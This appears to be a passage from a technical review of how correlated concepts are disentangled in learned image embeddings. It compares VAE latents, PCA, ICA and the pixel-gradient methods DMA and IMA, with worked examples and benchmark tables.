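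The resemblance may come from the independent noise that a VAE adds to each latent. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) showed that this noise makes some rotations of the latents better than others. Noise in a latent that strongly affects the image adds a lot of reconstruction error, so the encoder must store that latent precisely, but the prior penalty limits the total precision. Under that limit, the error is lowest when one latent has a large effect, the others have small effects, and their effects on the pixels are orthogonal. In an example with a linear decoder and two latents, the lowest achievable reconstruction error from noise was 24.5 in suitable coordinates and 52.4 after a 45-degree rotation (in the same arbitrary units).

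When concepts are correlated, most of the variation lies along the correlation line, so a latent that follows the line has a large effect and one that crosses it has a small effect. This is an inference, because Rolínek and colleagues did not study correlated concepts. On ordinary dSprites, the β-VAE's preference for one rotation of its latents helped disentanglement. The β-VAE scored 0.33 on their disentanglement score, but only 0.12 when they removed that preference by letting the noise be correlated across latents.

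Averaged scores can hide such a failure. The Shapes3D model that Träuble and colleagues used to illustrate the two mixed latents had the highest DCI score of the 180 trained at σ = 0.2. Some other scores could not detect the problem even in principle. The BetaVAE score, for example, uses a linear classifier to identify which concept a set of images has in common, so it would be perfect for any invertible linear mixture of the true concepts.

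### Combinations the models had never seen

Träuble and colleagues then gave the same model images that break the pattern, such as a large object at a small azimuth. The model reconstructed these images even though their combinations had numerically zero probability in training. When the researchers changed the other latents from these starting points, the remaining concepts changed as expected.

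A plot of the two mixed latents suggests why. Lines of equal size and lines of equal azimuth form a grid tilted relative to the latent axes, and the unseen combinations fall roughly where the grid would continue beyond the training data. Four other models, trained with object colour as one of the correlated concepts, showed similar patterns.

A tilted grid means the model mixed the concepts without collapsing them. A linear transformation could straighten it, and a regression on 100 labelled images removed most of the mixing. The embedding therefore contained the information that a discovery method needs, at least in the models inspected this way.

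But successful reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a classifier can use this structure. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested whether a classifier could recognise withheld combinations of shape and size from the latents, using dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. Accuracy was high on a random test set but often at chance level on the withheld combinations, and a linear classifier did even worse.

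Concepts may collapse when they are even more strongly correlated. Leemann and colleagues trained β-VAEs on Shapes3D with Gaussian concepts, then looked for better directions in the trained embeddings. Their methods improved on the VAE's own axes by a steady margin up to a correlation of 0.85, but the improvement disappeared above that. They suggest the two concepts may have collapsed in the embedding, but did not test this directly.

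### Is a merged direction a faithful explanation?

If a model has only ever needed one feature that runs from round red fruit to long yellow fruit, there is a good case that a direction combining shape and colour is correct. Maximising likelihood means matching the training data, including its correlations, and a single feature can do this compactly. An explanation should describe the model, and separate directions for shape and colour would suggest a distinction that the model does not make.

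Träuble and colleagues still wanted to separate correlated concepts because correlations can change in new data, because separation allows control over one concept at a time, and because merging can cause unfairness. They tested fairness by treating one of two correlated concepts as a protected attribute, and found that predictions of the other from the latents depended more strongly on it as the correlation grew. These are good reasons to want a different model, but they don't show that a merged direction misdescribes the existing one. For example, if a model will fail on short people with large feet because it merges height and foot size, a single "size" direction describes the model accurately and helps predict that failure.

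Whether a merged direction is faithful therefore depends on how the model responds when the concepts no longer vary together. If its output depends only on the combined feature, the merged direction is right, but labelling it "colour" would be wrong. The VAEs above kept a second latent for deviations from the pattern, so a merged direction alone would omit something they represent. The "candles" neuron in ResNet50 responded to dark images without pumpkins, so a direction for dark pumpkins would have misrepresented that model, no matter how often darkness and pumpkins occur together.

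Recent work on classifiers also distinguishes between concepts that occur together and concepts a model uses. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) examined the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each feature, it compared how often the feature is active together with the class and how strongly the network's weights connect the two. Some features were often active with the class but had little influence on it. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), methods that examine one concept at a time can therefore rate a concept the model never used as important because it is correlated with one the model did use.

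Even labelled directions can look merged when the encoder keeps the concepts separate. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted a direction for each of 40 labelled attributes in photographs of celebrities. "Beard" and "necktie", which both occur mostly in pictures of men, had similar directions. Their baseline method finds the direction in which embeddings change, on average, with the label, so a correlation between two concepts is enough to make their directions overlap. Suppose an encoder represents two concepts of equal variance along perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of equal length, and the concepts have a correlation of 0.6. The method returns d₁ + 0.6d₂ and d₂ + 0.6d₁, whose cosine similarity is 0.88, whereas that of d₁ and d₂ is 0.

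Erogullari and colleagues made the directions almost orthogonal, and each still detected its own attribute nearly as well as before. This suggests that the method had caused part of the overlap, but it doesn't prove it, because a direction that responds to men in general would also detect neckties fairly well in these photographs. Their image-editing examples are more direct evidence. Editing with the original necktie direction could also add a moustache, while the corrected direction added only the necktie.

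### Large pretrained encoders

VAEs trained on rendered scenes are a special case. Proposition 1 does not apply to encoders such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, or DINO, which learns from images alone, because they have no independent prior.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, first trained classifiers from scratch on varying shares of the possible concept combinations. When the training data covered less than about 10% of the combinations, the networks learned spurious features, and even a linear probe trained on all combinations could not recover the concepts well. From about 25%, such a probe recovered them almost perfectly, but the embedding became close to a sum of one vector per concept value only above about 75%. Using up to four times as many images of the same combinations helped little.

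A concept can therefore be linearly readable before the embedding has the additive form e = Dz. In that case, a probe with balanced labels will find the concept, but a discovery method that assumes e = Dz is not guaranteed to find it.

Pretrained encoders in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families keep concepts partly separate, but e = Dz describes their embeddings only roughly. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested these encoders on image sets with known concepts. A sum of one vector per concept value explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Probes recognised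 more unseen combinations of concepts in encoders that fitted the additive form better.

Co-occurrence in the training data still affects what CLIP recognises. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) counted how often pairs of words appeared together in 400 million captions, relative to chance. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with a second object. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet object was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs that co-occurred most than for the 5% that co-occurred least. The gap barely shrank with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest. Accuracy also fell, by up to 10 points, when they pasted into real photographs a small picture of something that rarely co-occurs with the main object.

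*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports a more favourable result. CLIP models of every size tested did consistently well at matching images and captions that combine familiar objects in new ways. The two results are compatible because a model can do well on new combinations overall and still do better on common ones.

Neither result shows whether the problem lies in the encoder or the classifier. Qu and Xie classified images by comparing them with embedded captions, and the embedding of the caption for "broom" may partly represent the things usually found near brooms. *SpurLens* (2025) comes closer to separating the two by testing the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Linear classifiers trained on the encoder's output still recognised objects better when the usual surroundings were present,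 by a margin similar to that of the full model, so the encoder seems partly responsible. But the margin shrank as the classifiers were trained on more images, so some of it came from the classifiers.

The experiments on additive structure used images with many controlled combinations of concepts, but they did not measure how often those concepts occurred together in pretraining. Qu and Xie measured co-occurrence, but they did not test whether a probe with balanced labels could separate the concepts. A direct test would take pairs of concepts with known co-occurrence in the pretraining data and probe the encoder on images that show all four combinations equally often.

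## Can concepts be separated by the pixels they change?

ICA relies on the statistics of the concepts, which change when the concepts are correlated. Leemann and colleagues instead look at how concepts produce an image. If a cow's colour affects one set of pixels and the ground's colour affects another, the two sets stay separate however often cows stand on grass. Their two methods therefore assume nothing about how concepts are distributed, but they make strong assumptions about the generating process g and the encoder f.

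### Where the idea comes from

Luigi Gresele, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues introduced one of these assumptions in 2021, in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. They illustrate it with a party where several people talk at once and several microphones record them. How each voice affects the recordings depends on where the speaker stands, and the speakers don't coordinate their positions. The paper expresses this geometrically by requiring the vectors that describe how each source changes the observations to be orthogonal. "Independent" refers to this lack of coordination between the effects and does not imply that the sources are statistically independent.

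Gresele and colleagues still kept statistical independence as a separate assumption. In nonlinear ICA, independence alone allows many false solutions, and they used orthogonality to exclude some of them. For example, the percentile construction always violates orthogonality if at least two observed variables depend on each other. They could exclude the rotated solutions only under extra conditions, including that g preserves angles. They did not prove that the sources are identifiable in general.

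Their theory also required as many observed variables as sources, but an image has far more pixels than concepts. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023), Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues extended the theory to this case and found that orthogonality still rules out several kinds of false solution.

Leemann and colleagues could drop the independence assumption because they start from a trained encoder. If the encoder has already undone the nonlinear part of g, only a matrix M remains to be found, and a condition on how the concepts change pixels can be enough to determine it.

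### Disjoint and orthogonal pixel changes

For an image with L pixels and K concepts, the Jacobian J_g(z) is a table with L rows and K columns. Column k shows how each pixel changes when concept k changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that no two columns are nonzero at the same pixel. Equivalently,

|J_g(z)|ᵀ |J_g(z)| is diagonal for every z,

where |·| replaces each entry by its absolute value. The pixels that belong to a concept may differ from image to image. A cow can stand on the left in one picture and on the right in another, as long as its colour and the ground's colour affect separate pixels in each.

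Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) assumes only that the columns are orthogonal:

J_g(z)ᵀ J_g(z) is diagonal for every z.

DMA implies IMA, because columns with no pixel in common have a dot product of zero. The reverse is false. The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) share both pixels but are orthogonal, because the products of their entries, 1 and −1, sum to zero.

### The faithful encoder

A discovery method can't observe g, but it can compute the encoder's Jacobian J_f. Each of its K rows is a map over the image that gives the sensitivity of one embedding coordinate to every pixel. For J_f to reveal the structure of J_g, Leemann and colleagues require a faithful encoder, which satisfies two conditions:

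- It keeps the concepts linearly, f(g(z)) = Dz, with D of full rank.
- It ignores every small pixel change that no change in the concepts could produce. If v is orthogonal to all columns of J_g(z), then J_f v = 0.

An encoder that meets the second condition is called "lazy". A faithful encoder for pictures of cows on grass would respond to the grass turning yellow but not to random noise, except for any part of the noise that resembles a change in the concepts.

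Together the conditions tie the two Jacobians to each other:

1. Differentiating f(g(z)) = Dz gives J_f J_g = D, so (D⁻¹J_f)J_g is the identity matrix. Row k of D⁻¹J_f therefore has product 1 with column k of J_g and product 0 with every other column.
2. Because the encoder is lazy, each row of D⁻¹J_f is a combination of the columns of J_g.
3. If these columns are orthogonal, only one vector meets both requirements: column k divided by its squared length.

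So after the correct unmixing, the encoder's gradient for a concept has the same shape as the concept's effect on the pixels. This holds under both DMA and IMA.

### Why disjoint gradients are enough

According to the DMA theorem, M recovers the concepts up to order and scale (Me = PSz) if g has disjoint mechanisms, f is faithful, and M is full-rank and makes the rows of MJ_f disjoint and nonzero at a single image.

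To see why, write M = ED⁻¹, so that MJ_f = E(D⁻¹J_f). The rows of D⁻¹J_f are disjoint, and E combines them. Suppose the first output combines two concepts, such as the cow's colour and the ground's colour. Its gradient then covers the pixels of both. At least one other output must also depend on one of these concepts, or E would not be invertible. The gradients of the two outputs then overlap, which contradicts the assumption. Each output can therefore depend on only one concept.

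### An example with four pixels

Let the first concept change pixels 1 and 2, and the second change pixels 3 and 4. The columns of J_g are (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), with squared lengths 5 and 10. Suppose the encoder mixes the concepts with

D = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

A faithful encoder then has a Jacobian with rows

(0.2, 0.4, 0.05, 0.15) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3).

Both coordinates respond to all four pixels, so neither looks like a single concept. But under DMA, each pixel belongs to only one concept, so each column of J_f shows how the encoder stores that concept. Columns 1 and 2 are multiples of (1, 0.5), the first column of D, and columns 3 and 4 are multiples of D's second column.

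Leemann and colleagues turn this into a closed-form solution: choose K linearly independent columns of J_f and invert the matrix they form. Columns 1 and 2 would not work together, because they belong to the same concept. Columns 1 and 3 give

M = [[0.2, 0.05], [0.1, 0.1]]⁻¹ ≈ [[6.67, −3.33], [−6.67, 13.33]].

Multiplying gives MD = diag(5, 10), so the outputs are 5z₁ and 10z₂. The rows of MJ_f are (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), which have no nonzero positions in common, as the theorem requires.

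The calculation did not use the distribution of z₁ and z₂, so the matrix M above would be the same whether their correlation was 0, 0.6 or 0.99.

In principle, M could even be found from images in which the two concepts always change together, because J_f measures the encoder's response to pixel changes that occur in none of them. But the encoder must then respond correctly to a change in one concept alone, which it may never have seen in training. Correlation no longer directly affects the search for M, but it can still make the encoder unfaithful.

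### Orthogonal gradients need a second image

Under IMA, the method looks for an M that makes the rows of MJ_f orthogonal. One image is not enough to identify the correct M. In the four-pixel example, the correct outputs have orthogonal gradients, but so do z₁ + 1.41z₂ and z₁ − 1.41z₂. Once the gradients are scaled to equal length, any rotation keeps them orthogonal. ICA has the same ambiguity after whitening.

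A second image resolves it if the effects of the concepts change by different factors. Let Σ(z) = MJ_f(MJ_f)ᵀ, whose diagonal contains the squared lengths of the output gradients. The IMA theorem requires Σ to be diagonal and of full rank at two images, z_a and z_b, and the ratios

Σ_ii(z_a) / Σ_ii(z_b)

to differ for all K outputs. Leemann and colleagues call this the condition of non-equal magnitude ratios. If g follows IMA and f is faithful, then Me = PSz.

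The closed-form solution, which resembles whitening followed by PCA, also shows how the proof works:

1. At the first image, compute J_f J_fᵀ and find a matrix U that turns it into the identity. This leaves only a rotation undetermined.
2. At the second image, compute J_f J_fᵀ again and apply U on both sides. The eigenvectors of the result give the rotation.
3. The eigenvectors are unique, up to order and sign, only if the eigenvalues differ, and the eigenvalues are the magnitude ratios (or their inverses).

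In the four-pixel example, g is linear, so J_g is the same for every image and both ratios are 1. IMA fails, although DMA succeeds. If the second concept changed its pixels twice as strongly in another image, the ratios would be 1 and 4 (or their inverses), and IMA would succeed too.

Leemann and colleagues illustrate the failure with a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky". If both concepts always affect their pixels equally strongly, IMA can't establish that this division is correct. The paper suggests "upper sky" and "lower sky" as an alternative, but mixing left and right can't produce those. It can produce overall brightness and the contrast between left and right, whose pixel changes are also orthogonal. DMA would reject that pair because brightness and contrast both affect the whole sky.

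The IMA solution also has a practical weakness. For any two such matrices, some M makes both diagonal, even if g violates IMA. A user who checks only those two images will therefore see orthogonal gradients, so detecting a violation requires at least three images.

### The loss used in practice

Real gradients are noisy, and no M makes them exactly disjoint. Leemann and colleagues therefore minimise a loss over many images:

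L(M) = E_x ‖A(x)A(x)ᵀ − I‖²_F

A(x) is MJ_f(x) with every entry replaced by its absolute value and each row then scaled to length 1. The squared Frobenius norm, ‖·‖²_F, is the sum of all squared entries. The diagonal of A(x)A(x)ᵀ is always 1, and each off-diagonal entry measures the overlap of two gradient maps, from 0 for none to 1 for maps identical up to scale. Removing the absolute values gives the IMA loss, which penalises the cosine between two gradients.

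In the four-pixel example, the two unprocessed embedding coordinates have an overlap of 0.82, so the loss is 1.33. The correct M reduces the loss to 0.

The algorithm computes the Jacobians, starts with M equal to the identity matrix and adjusts M by gradient descent while keeping the encoder fixed. It needs no concept labels or access to g, but it does need the encoder's gradients, so embeddings alone are not enough.

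### Two synthetic checks

Leemann and colleagues tested the theorems on two sets of simple images for which they could calculate J_g exactly. They built a faithful encoder for each set and mixed its outputs with a random matrix D.

| Dataset | What changes | DMA holds | IMA holds | Unequal ratios | Method that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourBars | the grey level of three bars, the vertical position of a fourth | yes | yes | no | DMA |
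| ColorBar | the colour, width and vertical position of one bar | no | yes | yes | IMA |

The closed-form solutions matched the predictions. Only DMA recovered the concepts on FourBars, with a DCI score of 1; only IMA recovered them on ColorBar. Gradient descent gave the same pattern, although IMA converged more slowly on ColorBar than DMA did on FourBars.

They also changed FourBars so that the concepts' effects varied in strength, which made it solvable by both DMA and IMA. They then added noise to the gradients. Without noise, both methods reached a DCI score above 0.9 after 500 steps. Both scores fell as the noise increased, with IMA slightly below DMA throughout. This may partly explain why DMA often did better on trained models, despite its stricter assumption.

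These checks support the theorems and the algorithms, but they used encoders that were faithful by construction. They give no evidence that trained encoders are faithful or that photographs satisfy either assumption.

### Colour and the object that has it

DMA suits concepts that belong to different parts of a scene, such as an animal and the ground, but not two properties of the same object. A fruit's colour affects all of its pixels and its shape affects those along its outline, so the two overlap there. Colour and texture can overlap across the whole fruit. These cases require the weaker assumption, IMA.

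Whether it does depends on the two properties. Consider a grey bar on a black background that fills three pixels completely and covers a fraction a of the pixel at each end. If its brightness is c, the five pixels have the values (ac, c, c, c, ac). Small changes have these effects:

- Brightness: (a, 1, 1, 1, a)
- Position: (−c, 0, 0, 0, c)
- Width: (c, 0, 0, 0, c)

Position is orthogonal to both brightness and width, because moving the bar darkens one end and brightens the other. Brightness and width are not orthogonal to each other, because increasing either one brightens both ends. For a = 0.5, the cosine between them is 0.38. If the bar filled 100 pixels instead of three, the cosine would be 0.07. IMA can therefore be a good approximation for the colour and outline of a large object with sharp edges.

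The assumption that different concepts change different pixels is a poor approximation for lighting. In the jack-o'-lantern example, darkness affects the whole picture, including the pumpkin. If a pumpkin fills a quarter of an evenly bright image, the cosine between the effects of pumpkin brightness and overall brightness is 0.5.

More pixels don't necessarily make the effects of different concepts orthogonal. Gresele and colleagues argue that orthogonality is natural in high dimensions, because two random directions are then almost always nearly orthogonal. For a 64 × 64 colour image, the typical cosine between them would be about 0.01. But this reasoning relies on all directions being equally likely, and the effects of real concepts follow objects and lighting.

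A violation can also go unnoticed. Take four pixels with the values

(z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂, z₂, z₂),

where z₁ is the pumpkin's own brightness and z₂ is the lighting. The true effects, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), overlap. But mixing them can produce (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which don't. With a faithful encoder, the DMA loss therefore reaches 0 at an M whose outputs are proportional to z₁ + z₂ and z₂. The second output is the lighting, as it should be, but the first is the pumpkin's brightness mixed with the lighting. A low loss shows that the gradients are disjoint, which is not proof that the concepts are separate.

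### Does a large classifier store concepts linearly?

A faithful encoder must store the concepts linearly, and theory gives some reason to expect that classifiers do. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves that standard supervised training can recover the underlying variables of the data up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that the variables lie on a sphere and cluster around one vector for each class.

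According to a newer, more limited theorem in *Complete or Sparse* (2026), the optimal encoder of a classifier with enough capacity linearly stores the part of the variables that determines the class probabilities. The remaining dimensions may be nonlinear or arbitrary, because they don't affect the training loss.

This matters when several concepts affect the classes only through their combination. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the probability of "jack-o'-lantern" depends only on a weighted sum of darkness and pumpkin shape. The theorem guarantees that the encoder stores this sum linearly, but not that it stores darkness and pumpkin shape separately. In that case, D might not have full rank. The guarantee can cover more concepts when there are many classes that depend on them in different ways.

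Uselis and colleagues ask what an embedding must look like for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. For concepts with two values each, they prove that the embedding must be a sum of vectors, one for each concept's value, and that different concepts must change it in orthogonal directions. The theorem assumes, as an idealisation, that the classifiers give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. In their tests, real encoders fitted this additive form only partly.

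Even if an embedding is exactly a sum of one vector per concept, it might not satisfy e = Dz when a concept has more than two values. For example, the vectors for ten hues could lie on a curve, so that no single direction represents hue. The theorems of Leemann and colleagues also assume that the embedding has as many coordinates as there are concepts, but a large classifier has hundreds or thousands of coordinates and an unknown number of concepts.

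### Does it ignore everything else?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence against the second condition. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, they measured how much of a classifier's gradient points towards realistic changes to an image. They trained a VAE with ten latents on handwritten digits and used it to generate a new dataset of 32 × 32 images. The realistic changes to each image were then known exactly, because they are the changes produced by small changes in the ten latents. They form the tangent space of the set of images.

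The measure is the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space, divided by the gradient's full length. A faithful encoder would score 1, and a random vector scores about √(10/1024), or 0.1. A classifier with more than 99% test accuracy scored 0.31 on average, so roughly 90% of its gradient's squared length came from changes that no realistic image would show.

In a user study, the gradients for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, scored 0.27. A random vector would score about 0.22 with the study's 144 latents and 32 × 32 colour images. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 × 256 pixels, the scores fell. They suspect that the problem gets worse as the number of pixels grows relative to the number of realistic changes, which would be a concern for large classifiers.

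The measurements are of class scores rather than embeddings, but they are still evidence that the encoder fails the condition. A class score before the final normalisation is usually a weighted sum of the last embedding's coordinates, so if the gradients of those coordinates all lay in the tangent space, the gradient of the class score would too. The condition is even stricter if the list of concepts covers only some of the realistic changes.

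An accurate classifier can still have this problem. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie in the tangent space for almost half of the images and are orthogonal to it for almost all of the other half. In their experiments, the gradients moved towards the tangent space early in training, then away from it as the network fitted the labels more closely.

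Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found the same weakness with a different test. They measured how much the outputs of ResNet18 classifiers changed when they added small perturbations to CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers with little or no robustness training reacted more strongly to unrealistic perturbations than to realistic ones of the same size. They also proved that, for very small random noise, a model is insensitive to unrealistic changes if and only if its gradients lie in the tangent space.

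The four-pixel example shows how sensitive the closed-form solution is to this. Adding (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0) to the first row of J_f doesn't change the embedding of any realistic image, because the vector is orthogonal to both columns of J_g, and the row still scores 0.90 on Bordt and colleagues' measure. But the second output is now 2.86z₁ + 10z₂ if we invert columns 1 and 3, and −2.5z₁ + 10z₂ if we invert columns 2 and 3. Averaging over many pixels and images, as the loss does, may cancel some of these errors, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

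Training can make a classifier more faithful in this respect. When Bordt and colleagues trained a network on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training, the score on the digits rose from 0.31 to 0.68. Srinivas and colleagues found that several kinds of robust training made networks less sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones, though too much of it reduced accuracy. These methods help someone who is about to train a model, but they don't explain an existing one.

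For an existing model, Leemann and colleagues suggest replacing the plain gradients in their loss with smoother measures of pixel importance. One is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input image. Bordt and colleagues found that it was closer to the tangent space than the plain gradient was on all six of their datasets. But the identifiability theorems cover only plain gradients.

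## How well does the pixel-based approach work on trained models?

DMA and IMA provably recover correlated concepts from a faithful encoder, but trained encoders are only approximately faithful. To see how much this matters, Leemann and colleagues analysed more than 300 trained embedding spaces, with five random seeds per setting. Most of the models were small (VAEs for 64 × 64 images and a simple classifier), and the largest was a ResNet50 trained on photographs of birds.

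### VAEs on rendered scenes

In the main experiment, they correlated two Shapes3D concepts with σ = 0.4, which gives a linear correlation of about 0.40, and trained four kinds of VAE. They tuned the hyperparameters separately for each kind of VAE and each correlation, so the VAE's own latents are a strong baseline. They then froze each model and ran PCA, ICA, IMA and DMA on its embedding. The table gives DCI scores averaged over all six concepts, computed on uncorrelated images.

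| VAE | Correlated pair | Own latents | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | floor colour, wall colour | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| β-VAE | orientation, wall colour | 0.581 | 0.310 | 0.540 | 0.602 | 0.624 |
| β-VAE | orientation, size | 0.491 | 0.324 | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| FactorVAE | floor colour, wall colour | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
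| FactorVAE | orientation, wall colour | 0.502 | 0.474 | 0.263 | 0.498 | 0.510 |
| FactorVAE | orientation, size | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.340 | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| β-TCVAE | floor colour, wall colour | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| β-TCVAE | orientation, wall colour | 0.613 | 0.421 | 0.497 | 0.652 | 0.664 |
| β-TCVAE | orientation, size | 0.659 | 0.450 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.748 |
| DIP-VAE-I | floor colour, wall colour | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
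| DIP-VAE-I | orientation, wall colour | 0.652 | 0.160 | 0.651 | 0.624 | 0.679 |
| DIP-VAE-I | orientation, size | 0.548 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.558 | 0.601 |

DMA scored best in 11 of the 12 rows. The exception is FactorVAE with orientation and size, where all four methods made the embedding worse. Its unprocessed latents had scored 0.712, the highest of any VAE, so they had less room for improvement.

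DMA scored 0.048 higher on average than the VAE's own latents. Standard errors were mostly between 0.01 and 0.06, so some of the smaller gains, such as the one from 0.502 to 0.510, could be due to chance. The gain from 0.497 to 0.641 is much harder to explain by chance.

PCA lowered the score in every row, probably more because of the VAE's prior than because of correlation. The prior pushes the informative latents towards equal variance, and PCA cannot distinguish between directions of equal variance. PCA did worst on DIP-VAE-I, which goes furthest towards equal variance by explicitly pushing its latents to be uncorrelated and have variance 1. ICA left the DIP-VAE-I scores almost unchanged, presumably because those latents were already close to ICA's solution.

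Scores over all six concepts understate the effect on the correlated pair, floor and wall colour. When Leemann and colleagues computed DCI on those two alone, the average over the four VAEs rose from 0.62 for the VAEs' own latents to 0.80 with IMA and 0.81 with DMA. ICA lowered it to 0.50. No linear method could achieve a perfect score over all six concepts. In one model they examined closely, no method could separate shape from size, probably because the encoder stored them nonlinearly.

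They also varied the correlation between floor and wall colour. The next table averages the six-concept scores over the four VAEs.

| Correlation width | Own latents | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

As the correlation grew, ICA got much worse while DMA hardly changed, which is what the theory predicts. But DMA's average stayed flat partly by chance, because DMA did badly on FactorVAE when the data was uncorrelated (0.385, with a standard error of 0.17). Without FactorVAE, its average falls from 0.72 to 0.66 as correlation is introduced, then stays there. DMA also has no advantage over the models' own latents when the concepts are uncorrelated.

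### Gaussian concepts and several correlations

ICA cannot recover Gaussian concepts even if they are independent. Leemann and colleagues therefore drew the Shapes3D concepts from a Gaussian and gradually increased the linear correlation between floor and wall colour. The β-VAE's own score began to fall once the correlation exceeded 0.5. DMA and IMA scored about 0.145 higher than the β-VAE up to a correlation of 0.85. Their advantage then disappeared, perhaps because the encoder had merged the two colours.

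A second series of experiments increased the number of correlated pairs, each at about 0.7 where the covariance matrix allowed it, until every concept was correlated with at least one other. DMA and IMA kept a roughly constant advantage over the β-VAE's own latents. PCA and ICA did no better than those latents in either series.

### Run time and noisy gradients

With 20,000 optimisation steps, DMA took about 19 minutes and IMA 17, compared with 5 for PCA or ICA. Cutting the steps to 8,000 made the run times roughly equal, and DMA still beat the model's own latents, PCA and ICA in 10 of the 12 settings. But in the first row of the Shapes3D table, DMA's score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, below the VAE's own latents. The standard error there was 0.14, so some runs had probably not converged.

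DMA usually beats IMA, which is surprising because IMA assumes less. The average difference over the 12 rows is 0.034 (the paper's text gives 0.047, which doesn't match its table). One reason may be that the floor, wall and object in Shapes3D occupy separate parts of the picture, so DMA's stricter assumption is roughly true for their colours.

Noise may be another reason, since DMA also kept a small lead in the synthetic test with noisy gradients. IMA can identify the right rotation only from differences between images, and noise can easily hide these differences.

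Smoother measures of pixel importance did not help DMA. At σ = 0.4, with floor and wall colour correlated, the average was 0.64 with plain gradients, 0.64 with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image and 0.61 with Integrated Gradients.

### A small classifier

Unlike a VAE, a classifier doesn't have to store enough information to reconstruct the image. Leemann and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes, which depended on four binary concepts: object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. They added label noise near the class boundaries and correlated two colour concepts. The embedding had six coordinates, and each method had to find four directions in it.

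| Method | No correlation | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own coordinates | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

When the concepts were uncorrelated, ICA performed best by a wide margin. Training for classification groups the embeddings into clusters, and ICA works well on such strongly non-Gaussian distributions. At σ = 0.2, ICA performed worse than DMA.

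ICA's score partly recovers at σ = 0.1 because the two correlated concepts are then almost one variable. The data resemble three independent concepts, which ICA can handle, so the higher score doesn't mean that ICA separated the correlated pair any better. DMA's score also rises with the correlation, and Leemann and colleagues explain both increases this way.

DMA's win is also modest. With four concepts, a direction that mixes only the two correlated ones scores at least 0.5. Under correlation, every method scored lower than that, so each must also have mixed in other concepts. Even without correlation, DMA scored only 0.369. That would make sense if this classifier's gradients, like those Bordt and colleagues measured, point mostly towards unrealistic changes. The comparison with the network's own coordinates is weak evidence, because the baseline simply took the first four of the six.

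### Photographs of a robot arm

On MPI3D-real, a dataset of robot arm photographs, the pixel-based approach lost most of its advantage over the VAE's own latents. The table averages the DCI scores over three correlated pairs: background and object colour, background colour and the first joint angle, and the two joint angles.

| VAE | Own latents | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
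| β-VAE | 0.306 | 0.148 | 0.207 | 0.347 | 0.310 |
| FactorVAE | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.076 | 0.206 | 0.194 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.350 | 0.326 | 0.225 | 0.303 | 0.308 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.216 | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.230 |

Over all 12 combinations of model and pair, the models' own latents averaged 0.269, IMA 0.268 and DMA 0.260. PCA and ICA were clearly worse, at 0.190 and 0.181.

DMA does less well on a second measure, the mutual information gap, which is how much more the best dimension reveals about each concept than the second-best does. On Shapes3D, DMA improved this score for every VAE except FactorVAE. On MPI3D-real, it lowered the score in all 12 cases, for example from 0.279 to 0.120 for β-TCVAE with background and object colour.

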